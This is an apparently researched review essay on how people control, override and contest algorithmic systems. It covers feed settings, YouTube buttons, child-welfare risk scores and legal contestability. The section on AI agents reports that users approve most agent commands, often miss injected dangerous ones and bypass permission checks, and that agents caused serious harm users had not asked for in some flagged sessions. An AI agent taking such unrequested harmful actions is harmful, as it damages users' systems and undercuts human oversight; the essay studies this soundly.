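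The most plausible explanation for the much larger effect in 2018 is that Vaccaro and colleagues showed only ten posts at a time. Participants had to move the slider to see any others, so even a random slider was useful. In the newer experiment, participants could scroll to see more. Hsu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a minute of casual browsing can't show how people would react to a fake setting after weeks of use. Both experiments also used sliders that changed the feed immediately, whereas many real controls have delayed or invisible effects.

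Hsu and colleagues think that placebo controls for feeds are rarely ethical, partly because many people get their news there. They allow for exceptions. For example, if someone with an eating disorder keeps asking for more dieting videos, a platform might quietly ignore the request, on the theory that the user would approve on reflection. The case is sympathetic, but it depends on the platform judging correctly what the user would approve of, and the user can't object to a decision they don't know about.

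### Do YouTube's buttons work?

A setting that works can still have effects its users don't intend. In a 2023 field experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's engagement and made their political opinions more conservative.

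Anyone can see when the order of posts has changed, but the effect of a button that reacts to a single video is harder to check, because recommendations change all the time for other reasons. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested four of YouTube's controls for Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla randomly assigned which signal each volunteer's button sent to YouTube: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from their watch history. A control group had a placebo button that sent nothing.

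Mozilla's *Quantitative study* counted bad recommendations by pairing each video a volunteer had rejected with every video YouTube later recommended to that person. Research assistants judged whether 44,434 of these pairs were too similar, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgments classified the rest of the roughly 163 million pairs. In one bad pair, a volunteer rejected a list of scary horror-film endings, and YouTube later recommended a list of scary horror-film openings from the same channel. In the control group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad recommendations, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*.

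Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing videos from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. These percentages come from the pairs that the assistants judged, which Mozilla had mostly chosen to include many likely matches. DataEthics reports that 39.3% of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that the controls didn't affect their recommendations at all.

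According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube rejected the criticism, saying that the method didn't take into account how its controls actually work. The objection has some merit. A person who presses "Don't recommend channel" has asked YouTube to drop one channel, but Mozilla also counted similar videos from other channels as failures. The button did fairly well at reducing recommendations from the rejected channel itself, which fell from about 0.4% of the total to 0.1%, though the label would lead most people to expect none. Mozilla acknowledged that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic for ever, and that what people watched afterwards might have justified some of the recommendations, but replied that YouTube offers no other tools for the job.

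In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) simulated users because real ones are unpredictable. In August 2022 they ran 140 scripted accounts, one of which failed. Each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. Afterward, the topic made up between 20% and 37% of the top ten recommendations on the account's homepage, on average. The accounts then tried to remove those recommendations, each repeating a single method up to 40 times, while accounts in a control group only refreshed the page.

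"Not interested" worked best. It cut the topic's share of the homepage by 88% on average, while the share rose by 32% in the control group. It also removed channels the account had never clicked on. However, no method significantly changed the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays.

Liu and colleagues also recruited 300 American adults who used YouTube for a survey. They dropped those who failed attention checks and weighted the remaining answers to match the age and gender of US users. The table shows the survey results alongside those of both experiments. The last column shows how people who had tried a button rated its effectiveness, from 1 to 5.

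| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Cut in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users who knew of it | Users' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones | 94% | 2.5 |

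### Why the two YouTube studies disagree

"Not interested" was the least effective button in one study and the most effective in the other. Both results can be right, because the experiments differed in several ways that would make their results differ.

The most obvious difference is persistence. The simulated accounts rejected videos on one topic up to 40 times in a row. Only 6,147 of Mozilla's 22,722 volunteers rejected any video at all, and those who did rejected about five each over nearly seven months, on whatever subjects annoyed them. The simulated accounts also did nothing else while rejecting videos. Real people keep watching, and someone who rejects one horror video may well watch another the next day, which gives YouTube a reason to keep recommending horror.

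The accounts also had much less history to undo, because YouTube's only record of their tastes was 40 videos on one subject, while a volunteer might have used the site for years. Liu and colleagues checked the recommendations as soon as the clicking ended, and an average run took less than six hours, whereas Mozilla kept counting for weeks and months. Mozilla found that bad recommendations became rarer with time in every group, but the buttons' relative effect stayed about the same, so the timing of the measurements probably matters less than the other differences.

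Another difference is that Liu and colleagues measured the 88% on the homepage alone, while Mozilla combined homepage recommendations with those beside videos. Mozilla also found the buttons slightly more effective on the homepage. The suggestions beside a video seem to depend mainly on what is playing, so someone who opens a video on an unwanted topic will probably see more videos on that topic, whichever buttons they have clicked before.

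The two studies may rank the buttons differently partly because they counted different things. In the simulation, blocking a channel removed it almost completely, but other channels on the same topic took its place, and Liu and colleagues counted those as failures. Mozilla looked for videos that closely resembled a rejected one. Many of these probably came from the same channel, so blocking it would have removed a lot of them. This can't fully explain the difference, because "Don't recommend channel" also did best in Mozilla's data when the researchers considered only pairs from different channels. Users' ratings are consistent with Mozilla's ranking.

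Liu and colleagues' result shows how much the button can do for someone who uses it relentlessly and stops watching the topic. But each combination of topic and method had only five accounts with ten homepage recommendations each, so a drop from 18% to zero means nine fewer videos. Mozilla's result is a better guide to what people get from normal use. YouTube may also have changed its system since both teams collected their data.

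Many users won't get even that much, because about 44% of those surveyed didn't know that "Not interested" existed. YouTube puts it in a menu behind three dots, whereas the much less effective "Dislike" button is visible under the video, and nearly everyone knew about it. Mozilla's extension allowed a rough test of how much this matters. Volunteers who had its one-click "Stop Recommending" button gave 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, and volunteers without it gave 37. That difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few people clicked far more than the rest. Among people who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, a significant difference.

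### Finding settings, and misreading them

Many Facebook users may not know which settings exist. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) catalogued the settings on major social media and search sites and found 120 on Facebook and 20 on Instagram. They then asked 75 people online whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed, 24 of which were real and 11 made up. Participants got 23 right on average, one fewer than if they had answered "yes" every time. On a stricter measure that accounted for the made-up settings, half did no better than chance. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident but no more accurate.

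Many participants didn't believe that Facebook had any settings for personalised advertising. In a second, in-person study, one participant refused even to look for such a setting, reasoning that "the Zuck wants money and ads are how he does it". The setting existed, but distrust of the company kept the participant from using it, which is the reverse of the placebo effect.

The 36 people in that study logged in to their own accounts and tried to find settings for six tasks, such as turning off birthday notifications. All of them struggled with at least one task. Many looked for birthday notifications under "Events". Facebook was changing its notification page at the time, and the new version put the sound setting for private messages under "Browser". People took an average of 34 seconds to find that setting on the old page and 73 seconds on the new one.

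More seriously, some people chose the wrong setting and thought they had succeeded. The last task was to delete their account permanently. Ten people chose "deactivate", which only suspends an account, and eight of them believed it would delete the account. None of the four people who saw a newer page with the two options side by side made this mistake, though four is too few to prove much. In the task on advertising, four people switched off "Ads Based on Data from Partners", which doesn't affect ads based on information in a person's own profile. Facebook's explanation of that setting was more than 153 words long.

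Afterwards the researchers gave participants a tour of the settings and let them change any they liked. Of the 35 who completed it, 33 changed at least one setting, which suggests that people want to use settings once they see them, though having a researcher show them around must have encouraged this. Eight wrongly expected that turning off personalised ads, or removing advertisers or interests, would reduce the number of ads. Some participants had also forgotten changes they had made, including one who was surprised to find that they had unfollowed their own mother.

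Each of these settings did what its description said, so none was a placebo. But a person who deactivates an account and thinks it is gone is in much the same position as someone using a placebo control, because both believe they have done something they haven't and nothing on the screen shows their mistake. Settings can also stop working without the user's knowledge. Hsu and colleagues point out that some people in the earlier news feed study had chosen to see the newest posts first and didn't know that Facebook automatically switched them back to its own ranking after a while.

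### Feeds that people write for themselves

Buttons and settings limit people to requests that the platform has thought of. "Not interested" can't convey whether the problem is the topic, the presenter or the tone. Some newer systems let people describe the feed they want in their own words, and use a language model to turn the description into something software can act on. One is Bonsai, which Omar El Malki and colleagues presented in 2025 for the social network Bluesky. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) report in *Pilot* that people liked being able to see how Bonsai built their feeds, but found that using it took more work than they were used to.

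Pilot also runs on Bluesky, which allows outsiders to build feeds. Its first version had no language model. People chose sources, then filtered or weighted posts by keyword and author. For example, a weight of +2 on a word moved posts containing it up the feed. One of the seven people who tried it narrowed a science feed with the word "education", then widened it by adding "student" and found relevant posts they hadn't expected. Others could describe what they wanted in a sentence but couldn't think of a keyword that captured it.

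Goyal and colleagues therefore added plain-language requests. A language model turns each request into draft rules that the user can accept or reject, but it doesn't rank posts. Ten people compared three versions. The simplest had only preference buttons on each post. The second added filters, plain-language requests and a visible list of the user's stored preferences. The fullest also had inferred topics, adjustable weights, an explanation of why each post appeared and a history with undo. All three used the same sources and ranking method, so any differences came from the controls.

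More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work, and several people found a simpler version more demanding. With the simple buttons, the software had to guess why someone disliked a post, and it guessed wrong for seven participants. People's trust depended more on whether they could see that the system had followed a request, and correct it if it hadn't, than on how much they could express. Bellotti and Edwards had asked for much the same from context-aware systems in 2001. Goyal and colleagues also describe "preference debt", in which quick reactions pile up as stored rules and someone later has to clear out the ones that no longer fit.

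Seven and ten people are enough to discover such problems but not to estimate how common they are. The sessions also couldn't show whether people would keep maintaining a feed over time. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested that more directly in a ten-day field study of Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users write preferences such as "see more scientific fun facts" or "avoid video games". While they scroll, Compass occasionally asks whether a video fits a preference, or suggests a new preference after they dislike something.

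YouTube doesn't let outsiders change its algorithm, so Compass works around it. When a user wants to avoid a topic, Compass deletes matching videos from the page before the user reaches them. When too few videos match a "see more" preference, it searches for the topic in a background tab, then watches and likes some of the results as if it were the user. If this doesn't work quickly enough, it inserts matching videos into the feed. The Facebook users who gave extra likes to keep a friend in their feed were doing by hand something similar to Compass's automated likes.

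Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a reduced version to seven, and asked them to complete up to five half-hour sessions. Both versions let people write preferences and filtered out what they wanted to avoid. The reduced version steered YouTube only once for each new "see more" preference, unless the user pressed a button on a separate page, and it never prompted people while they scrolled.

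| Average per person | Compass | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed matching "see more" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rating of their control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. The seven people with the reduced version wrote and deleted preferences about as often as the Compass group, so they seem to have cared just as much about their feeds, but they refined only one preference between them in the whole study. One forgot that the system existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". There was no significant difference for topics that people wanted to avoid, presumably because both versions filtered those automatically.

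The gap in matching videos was largest at the start. Feeds in the reduced version improved faster from session to session but were still behind at the end, so a longer study might have found a smaller difference. The participants were mostly young people whom the researchers knew or reached by word of mouth. Both systems accepted written preferences, so the study can't show how either would compare with YouTube's own buttons.

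Unlike most earlier researchers, Barua and colleagues measured both what people saw and how much control they felt, and both rose. But the feeling of control may not have come from the change in the feed. Compass displays a notice whenever it adjusts something, and its designers say the main value of inserting videos is to give people an immediate sense that the feed is responding. A third group that saw the same notices but had no changes made to their feed, like the people given Hsu and colleagues' placebo slider, would have shown how much of the feeling the notices produce by themselves.

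## What happens when people can override an algorithm?

An override changes one particular output before it takes effect, whereas settings and feedback buttons affect what a system will do later. The two usual reasons for allowing overrides are that people accept a system more readily if they can change its answers, and that they can catch its mistakes. A token power to change answers may be enough to win people over, but catching mistakes requires people who can tell when the system is wrong and are free to act on that judgment.

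### How little control people need

Statistical formulas tend to forecast things like exam results and reoffending better than people do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that most people were willing to rely on such a formula until they saw it make mistakes. After that they preferred human forecasts, even if they had watched the formula do better, a pattern the researchers called algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the researchers later tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts.

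Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to forecast the student's percentile rank on a standardised maths test. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. The researchers told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and before starting they chose whether it would be based on the model's forecasts or their own. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose them.

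| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model: 288 people in a lab | Chose the model: 816 people online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Replace any 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Move each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

(The lab figures leave out a fourth group, who saw every forecast and could use it however they liked.)

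Almost as many people chose to use the algorithm when they could move its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could move them by up to ten. A two-percentile change makes hardly any difference when the typical error is 17.5 percentiles, and people with that limit changed the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

The groups that could change the model forecast more accurately and earned more because fewer of them rejected it and relied on their own judgment, not because their changes were good. In a third experiment, researchers randomly assigned 818 online participants a forecasting method for the first round, then let them choose one for the second. The average error in that second round was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust its forecasts by up to ten, 20.3 for those who could change them freely and 24.5 for those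 who relied on themselves. The difference between the first two isn't statistically significant. Because people chose their second-round methods, the groups may have differed in other ways, but in the first round, too, people who had to use the model unchanged did significantly better than those who could change its forecasts freely.

Being able to change the model's forecasts also made people more willing to use them unchanged later. In the second round, 30% of those who had had this control chose to do so, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. Feedback may explain part of the difference, since people who had only watched the model had no forecasts of their own to learn from.

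Dietvorst and colleagues advise managers to let employees make limited adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts. This is good advice if the algorithm is better than the employees and they have no information that the algorithm lacks. The experiments were designed so that both conditions held. Participants couldn't learn, for example, that a student had been ill on the day of the test. Under the two-percentile limit, someone who knew this and could tell that the forecast was 40 percentiles too high could have lowered it by only two. Such adjustments do change the forecast, but they do little to correct serious errors.

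Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and noted that many already take advice from services such as Kayak and Netflix. This may be compatible with findings of algorithm aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues also saw most people choose the algorithm before they had seen it err.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

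It is hard to study outside the laboratory whether people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, because researchers cannot ethically give social workers false risk scores. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault showed social workers false scores.

Workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to "screen in", or send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records on a family to predict whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will remove the child from home. It shows a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to send it for investigation. A fault made some database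 queries return zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong for more than a year.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score that workers saw with the score the tool should have shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. Workers investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool arrived, but they shifted toward the cases it rated as risky. The chance of investigation rose from 58% to 71% for cases that should have had the mandatory label.

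The workers hadn't followed the score blindly either. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were as likely to be investigated as cases that had it, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators who then visited the families mostly agreed with these choices. In the 11 to 15 range, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

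Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high, with clear evidence of correction only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake. A score that is too low may leave a child in danger, while one that is too high can put a family through an unwarranted investigation. Some investigations of mislabeled cases may have been justified anyway, since a case that should have scored 17 is not low-risk.

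De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did so well because they could still look up the records behind the score, which were correct even when the tool had misread them, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. Workers hired later might not do as well. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have helped workers notice the zeros, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to check the records.

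The study is retrospective, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered. It also counts a score as correct if it is the one the tool should have produced, but that score could still be wrong about the child.

### Who narrowed the racial gap?

A tool that works as intended can still treat groups differently. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions workers in Allegheny County made while using a risk-scoring tool with a hypothetical policy of investigating every case that scored 15 or more, the range the tool labels high-risk. That policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' decisions was 9 points.

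The county then sent the researchers better data, because the old files sometimes misidentified children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all their analyses with it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
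| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main result held on the new data, but the comparison is a little less even. Cheng and colleagues had chosen a cut-off of 15 partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. On the new data, it would lead to investigations of about 59% of Black and white children together, compared with the workers' 47%. In the original analysis, at least, the workers' racial gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cut-off they tried.

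The researchers withdrew any claim about whether the tool or the workers were more accurate after a second analysis reversed the result. In the first analysis, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. They also had doubts about the measure, which counts an investigation as correct if the authorities later remove the child or someone soon makes another report, because the decision to investigate itself affects both outcomes.

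In July 2021 the researchers also watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Only some workers were consciously trying to reduce racial disparities. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families with long histories of using public services too high, and in the county those families are more often Black. In one case the tool gave a family its highest score, 20, but the caseworker saw no point in an investigation because the child was already in custody. Five caseworkers considered race because they thought people report Black families too readily.

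Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that Cheng's tool-only policy is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared decisions before and after the county adopted it, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, and the tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, nearly half. Two of the three researchers had helped write the county's report on developing the tool, so they have a stake in the results, but their study answers the more practical question of how decisions changed once workers had the tool.

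Both accounts can be true, because the workers reduced the disparity that the tool alone would have produced, and the tool may still have brought disparity below its level before the tool arrived. But the two studies suggest different lessons about overrides. Cheng and colleagues found that discretion helped, while most of the reduction that Rittenhouse and colleagues found came from the highest-risk cases, in which the tool recommends investigation by default and a supervisor must justify any exception. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that workers' decisions differed less from one another after the tool was introduced. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere that gave child-protection workers a risk score, found the reduction in racial disparity among low-risk children instead.

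### Green's case against relying on overseers

The Allegheny workers are the most encouraging example of human oversight in this literature, but governments often write rules as though they were typical. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policy documents from around the world, most of them laws or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence shows that they mostly can't.

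Green presents evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and stop checking. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Detroit police arrested a man based on a match that was plainly wrong. American judges, by contrast, often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which keeps more people in jail, and they tend to be harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. Green concludes that people both follow and overrule algorithms when they shouldn't.

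Green also doubts the usual remedies. Experiments have found that explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

If oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it may be worse than no rule, because it makes a bad tool look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about it. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may only support decisions judges would have reached anyway, because a score can improve decisions only by influencing them.

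Green also criticizes guidance that treats frequent overrides as proof of real oversight. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to overrule it regularly, Green argues, they should fix it or stop using it. Requiring a human decision also shifts blame from the agency leaders who chose the tool to front-line staff. The DWP's assurance that "real people always make the final call" is the kind of statement Green objects to.

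Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it for important decisions. The justification would have to include evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve it. Green doesn't propose full automation.

The Allegheny results are the obvious objection to Green's argument, but they are largely compatible with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that trained workers with access to the records can catch an algorithm's errors, while Green argues that a government may not assume they will. Green gives the study half a sentence and contrasts it with one in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. Green would require evidence like De-Arteaga's before a tool goes live, whereas Allegheny County got it only because its tool malfunctioned.

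*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, complicates Green's picture of them. It reports that judges commonly override algorithms, and that in one study some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they picked out relevant facts that it lacked. The study covered only 62 judges, and a rule that let the good ones override the algorithm would let the others do so too. The review also describes a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm. The advice helped, but people probably gained nothing by departing from it.

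Other writers accept that overseers often fail but blame the job they are given. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on overseers' attention and on technical features, and have neglected the design of the work itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that for real oversight, overseers need to know that they may override the system, to have practised on cases where it was known to be wrong, and to be able to slow things down without harming their careers. The hotline workers met at least some of these conditions. These are sensible proposals, but Green would want to see them tested.

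### Making people think before they see the advice

Some researchers have tried changing when the advice appears. Cognitive forcing functions are interface features meant to make people think about a case before they accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in 2021, with 199 participants. One made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Together these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply adding explanations did, though the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

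In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, people stayed closer to the model's forecast when they saw it before making their own. They ended up 8.2 percentiles away from it on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. Seeing it first improved their accuracy because the model was better than they were. Delaying advice protects people from a bad algorithm, but it also means they get less help from a good one.

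Allegheny County's ordinary procedure included something like a forcing function, since caseworkers gathered the facts and wrote down their own recommendation before they ran the tool. Nobody has tested whether this is why caseworkers caught the wrong scores, and the supervisors who made the final decisions saw the score along with the report.

Better interfaces for overseers may still do little for the people the decisions are about. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on oversight focuses on the operator and should also examine whether the person being judged can question the decision. For example, a family gets some protection from a careful caseworker but has no say in how much care the caseworker takes.

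### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, so the user can override the agent each time. Supervising an agent differs from reviewing a risk score because it may involve hundreds of small decisions in an afternoon, and most of the agent's requests are harmless.

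People who can override an algorithm rarely do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run commands. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier trained to spot risky actions blocked 89% of the same commands.

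Anthropic was testing its own product, and the company gains when customers let its agent run for longer. The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, which might have made them careless. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless ones. Still, the decline over a session fits Norman's account of cockpits with so many alarms that crews stopped trusting them. Among real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users pick their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

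Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

People pay more attention when they are asked about bigger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. This rate doesn't measure how well people spot danger, because rejecting a plan often just means wanting something else. But developers have opinions about plans, and often don't about single commands. Asking permission for every command violates Bellotti and Edwards's old rule of asking only where the doubt is significant, and users respond by approving nearly everything.

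Anthropic's earlier figures on how people supervise its agent are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions this rises to over 40%, according to Blockchain News, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop could mean that the agent needed less correction or that people were checking less, and the count alone doesn't show which.

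The earlier findings therefore apply only partly to AI agents. Dietvorst's participants accepted an algorithm once they had a little control over it, and agent users also seem to grow comfortable with less control, though probably in large part because agents have improved. Green's doubts about overseers hold up well for step-by-step approval, at least on Anthropic's evidence. The Allegheny result doesn't transfer, for fairly clear reasons. Hotline workers had the family's records, had made up their own minds first and were dealing with a real child, whereas a developer answering a fiftieth permission request has only a line of code to go on.

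Studies of AI agents at work are scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, describes most research on overseeing AI as either artificial checking tasks or theory. Anthropic's figures don't include how often people undo what an agent has done. That matters more as people switch from approving actions to interrupting them, because an interruption can come after the action has taken effect, when it is no longer an override. A developer can easily restore an overwritten scratch file, but may not be able to recover rows deleted from a company's live database.

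## What makes a decision open to challenge, in design and in law?

People who don't operate a system can't override it, so a benefit claimant whose payments have stopped or a driver who has been fined has to challenge the decision from outside. Designers increasingly want people to have a say in a system while developers are still building it, whereas the law mostly offers a review after a decision has gone against someone.

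### What Australians expected of a right to contest

In April 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on eight voluntary principles for ethical AI. The seventh, contestability, said that anyone affected by an algorithm should have an "efficient process" for challenging its use or output. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) read the 116 published responses and analysed the 65 that mentioned appeals, remedies or related ideas. Most came from academics and companies, and few came from the people such systems are most likely to make decisions about.

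Respondents agreed that contestability should protect individuals but disagreed about why it matters. Some saw it as a democratic right in itself, others as a way to achieve accountability or fairness. This affects practice. If contestability only serves transparency, for instance, a company could publish an explanation and argue that it needn't offer an appeal.

Most respondents had in mind the existing processes for challenging human decisions, such as a complaint to the organisation, followed by an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Many also wanted a person to do the review. National Australia Bank objected that a person who remakes a decision may introduce bias and inconsistency. Lyons and colleagues wonder whether respondents were relying on what was familiar to them. Existing reviews are meant to catch human errors, and it isn't obvious what someone reviewing an algorithm's decision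 should do. The reviewer could check the input data, test the model or decide the case again, with or without seeing the original output.

The responses left four questions for whoever sets up a process:

- What can people contest? Some respondents wanted to include the system's design, its training data and the part played by staff, as well as its output.
- Who can contest? Suggestions included class actions and representatives acting for people who lack time or money. Victoria's information commissioner would have included people whom a system might affect in future.
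- Who has to answer? One group of academics proposed whoever has the power to fix the problem or pay compensation.
- Who does the review? The organisation itself can reverse a decision fastest, though Adobe warned that small firms would find this a burden. Courts are independent but slow and expensive.

People also have to know that a decision exists and that they can challenge it, and they have to understand enough of the reasons for it to judge whether a challenge is worth the effort. No respondent described how someone would lodge a challenge.

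### Features and practices of a contestable system

According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, the most systematic design framework is one that Kars Alfrink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology published in 2022. It combines five features of the system with six practices for the people who develop, run and oversee it. In *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology* (2023), Alfrink's example of public AI is the scan car, which drives around Dutch cities monitoring public space with machine vision. The tables give a hypothetical version of each element for a city that uses scan cars to read number plates and fine drivers who haven't paid for parking.

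| Feature | What it could look like with scan cars |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second system, which another organisation runs, checks each plate reading, and a person looks at cases where the two disagree |
| Interactive control over automated decisions | An inspector can cancel a fine before it goes out, and a driver can add facts, such as a disabled badge that the camera missed |
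| Explanations of system behaviour | The letter gives the photograph, time and place, the parking rule and the reason for having the rule |
| Human review and intervention requests | A driver, or someone acting for them, can argue the case with an official who has the power to cancel the fine |
| Tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties | The city publishes how the supplier built the system and how often it misreads plates |

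| Practice | What it could look like with scan cars |
|---|---|
| Safeguards before development | Before buying the cars, the city assesses whom they might harm and makes an appeal route a condition of purchase |
| Agonistic approaches to development | Residents, delivery drivers and disabled people argue with the developers about what should count as a violation |
| Quality assurance during development | The city tries the cars on a few streets and corrects faults before it issues real fines |
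| Quality assurance after deployment | Staff track successful objections by street to find recurring errors |
| Risk mitigation | The city trains its inspectors and tells residents what the cameras can't recognise |
| Third-party oversight | An independent auditor inspects the software, including parts that the supplier keeps secret |

In political theory, "agonistic" describes the view that conflict is a normal and useful part of democratic life. In this framework, it means that developers should expect the people affected to disagree, and should keep debating with them instead of consulting them once.

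The framework requires much more than an appeals form. An official who can only confirm that the software worked as intended would not satisfy it. But Alfrink and colleagues built it from academic papers, many of which hadn't tested their recommendations, and they left testing the framework to later work. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* finds that the framework also covers too little of how the organisation running a system behaves. A city might have every feature in the table and still ignore an inspector who reports that the cameras misread foreign plates. The article therefore treats contestation as something both staff and decision subjects do, and compares it to whistleblowing.

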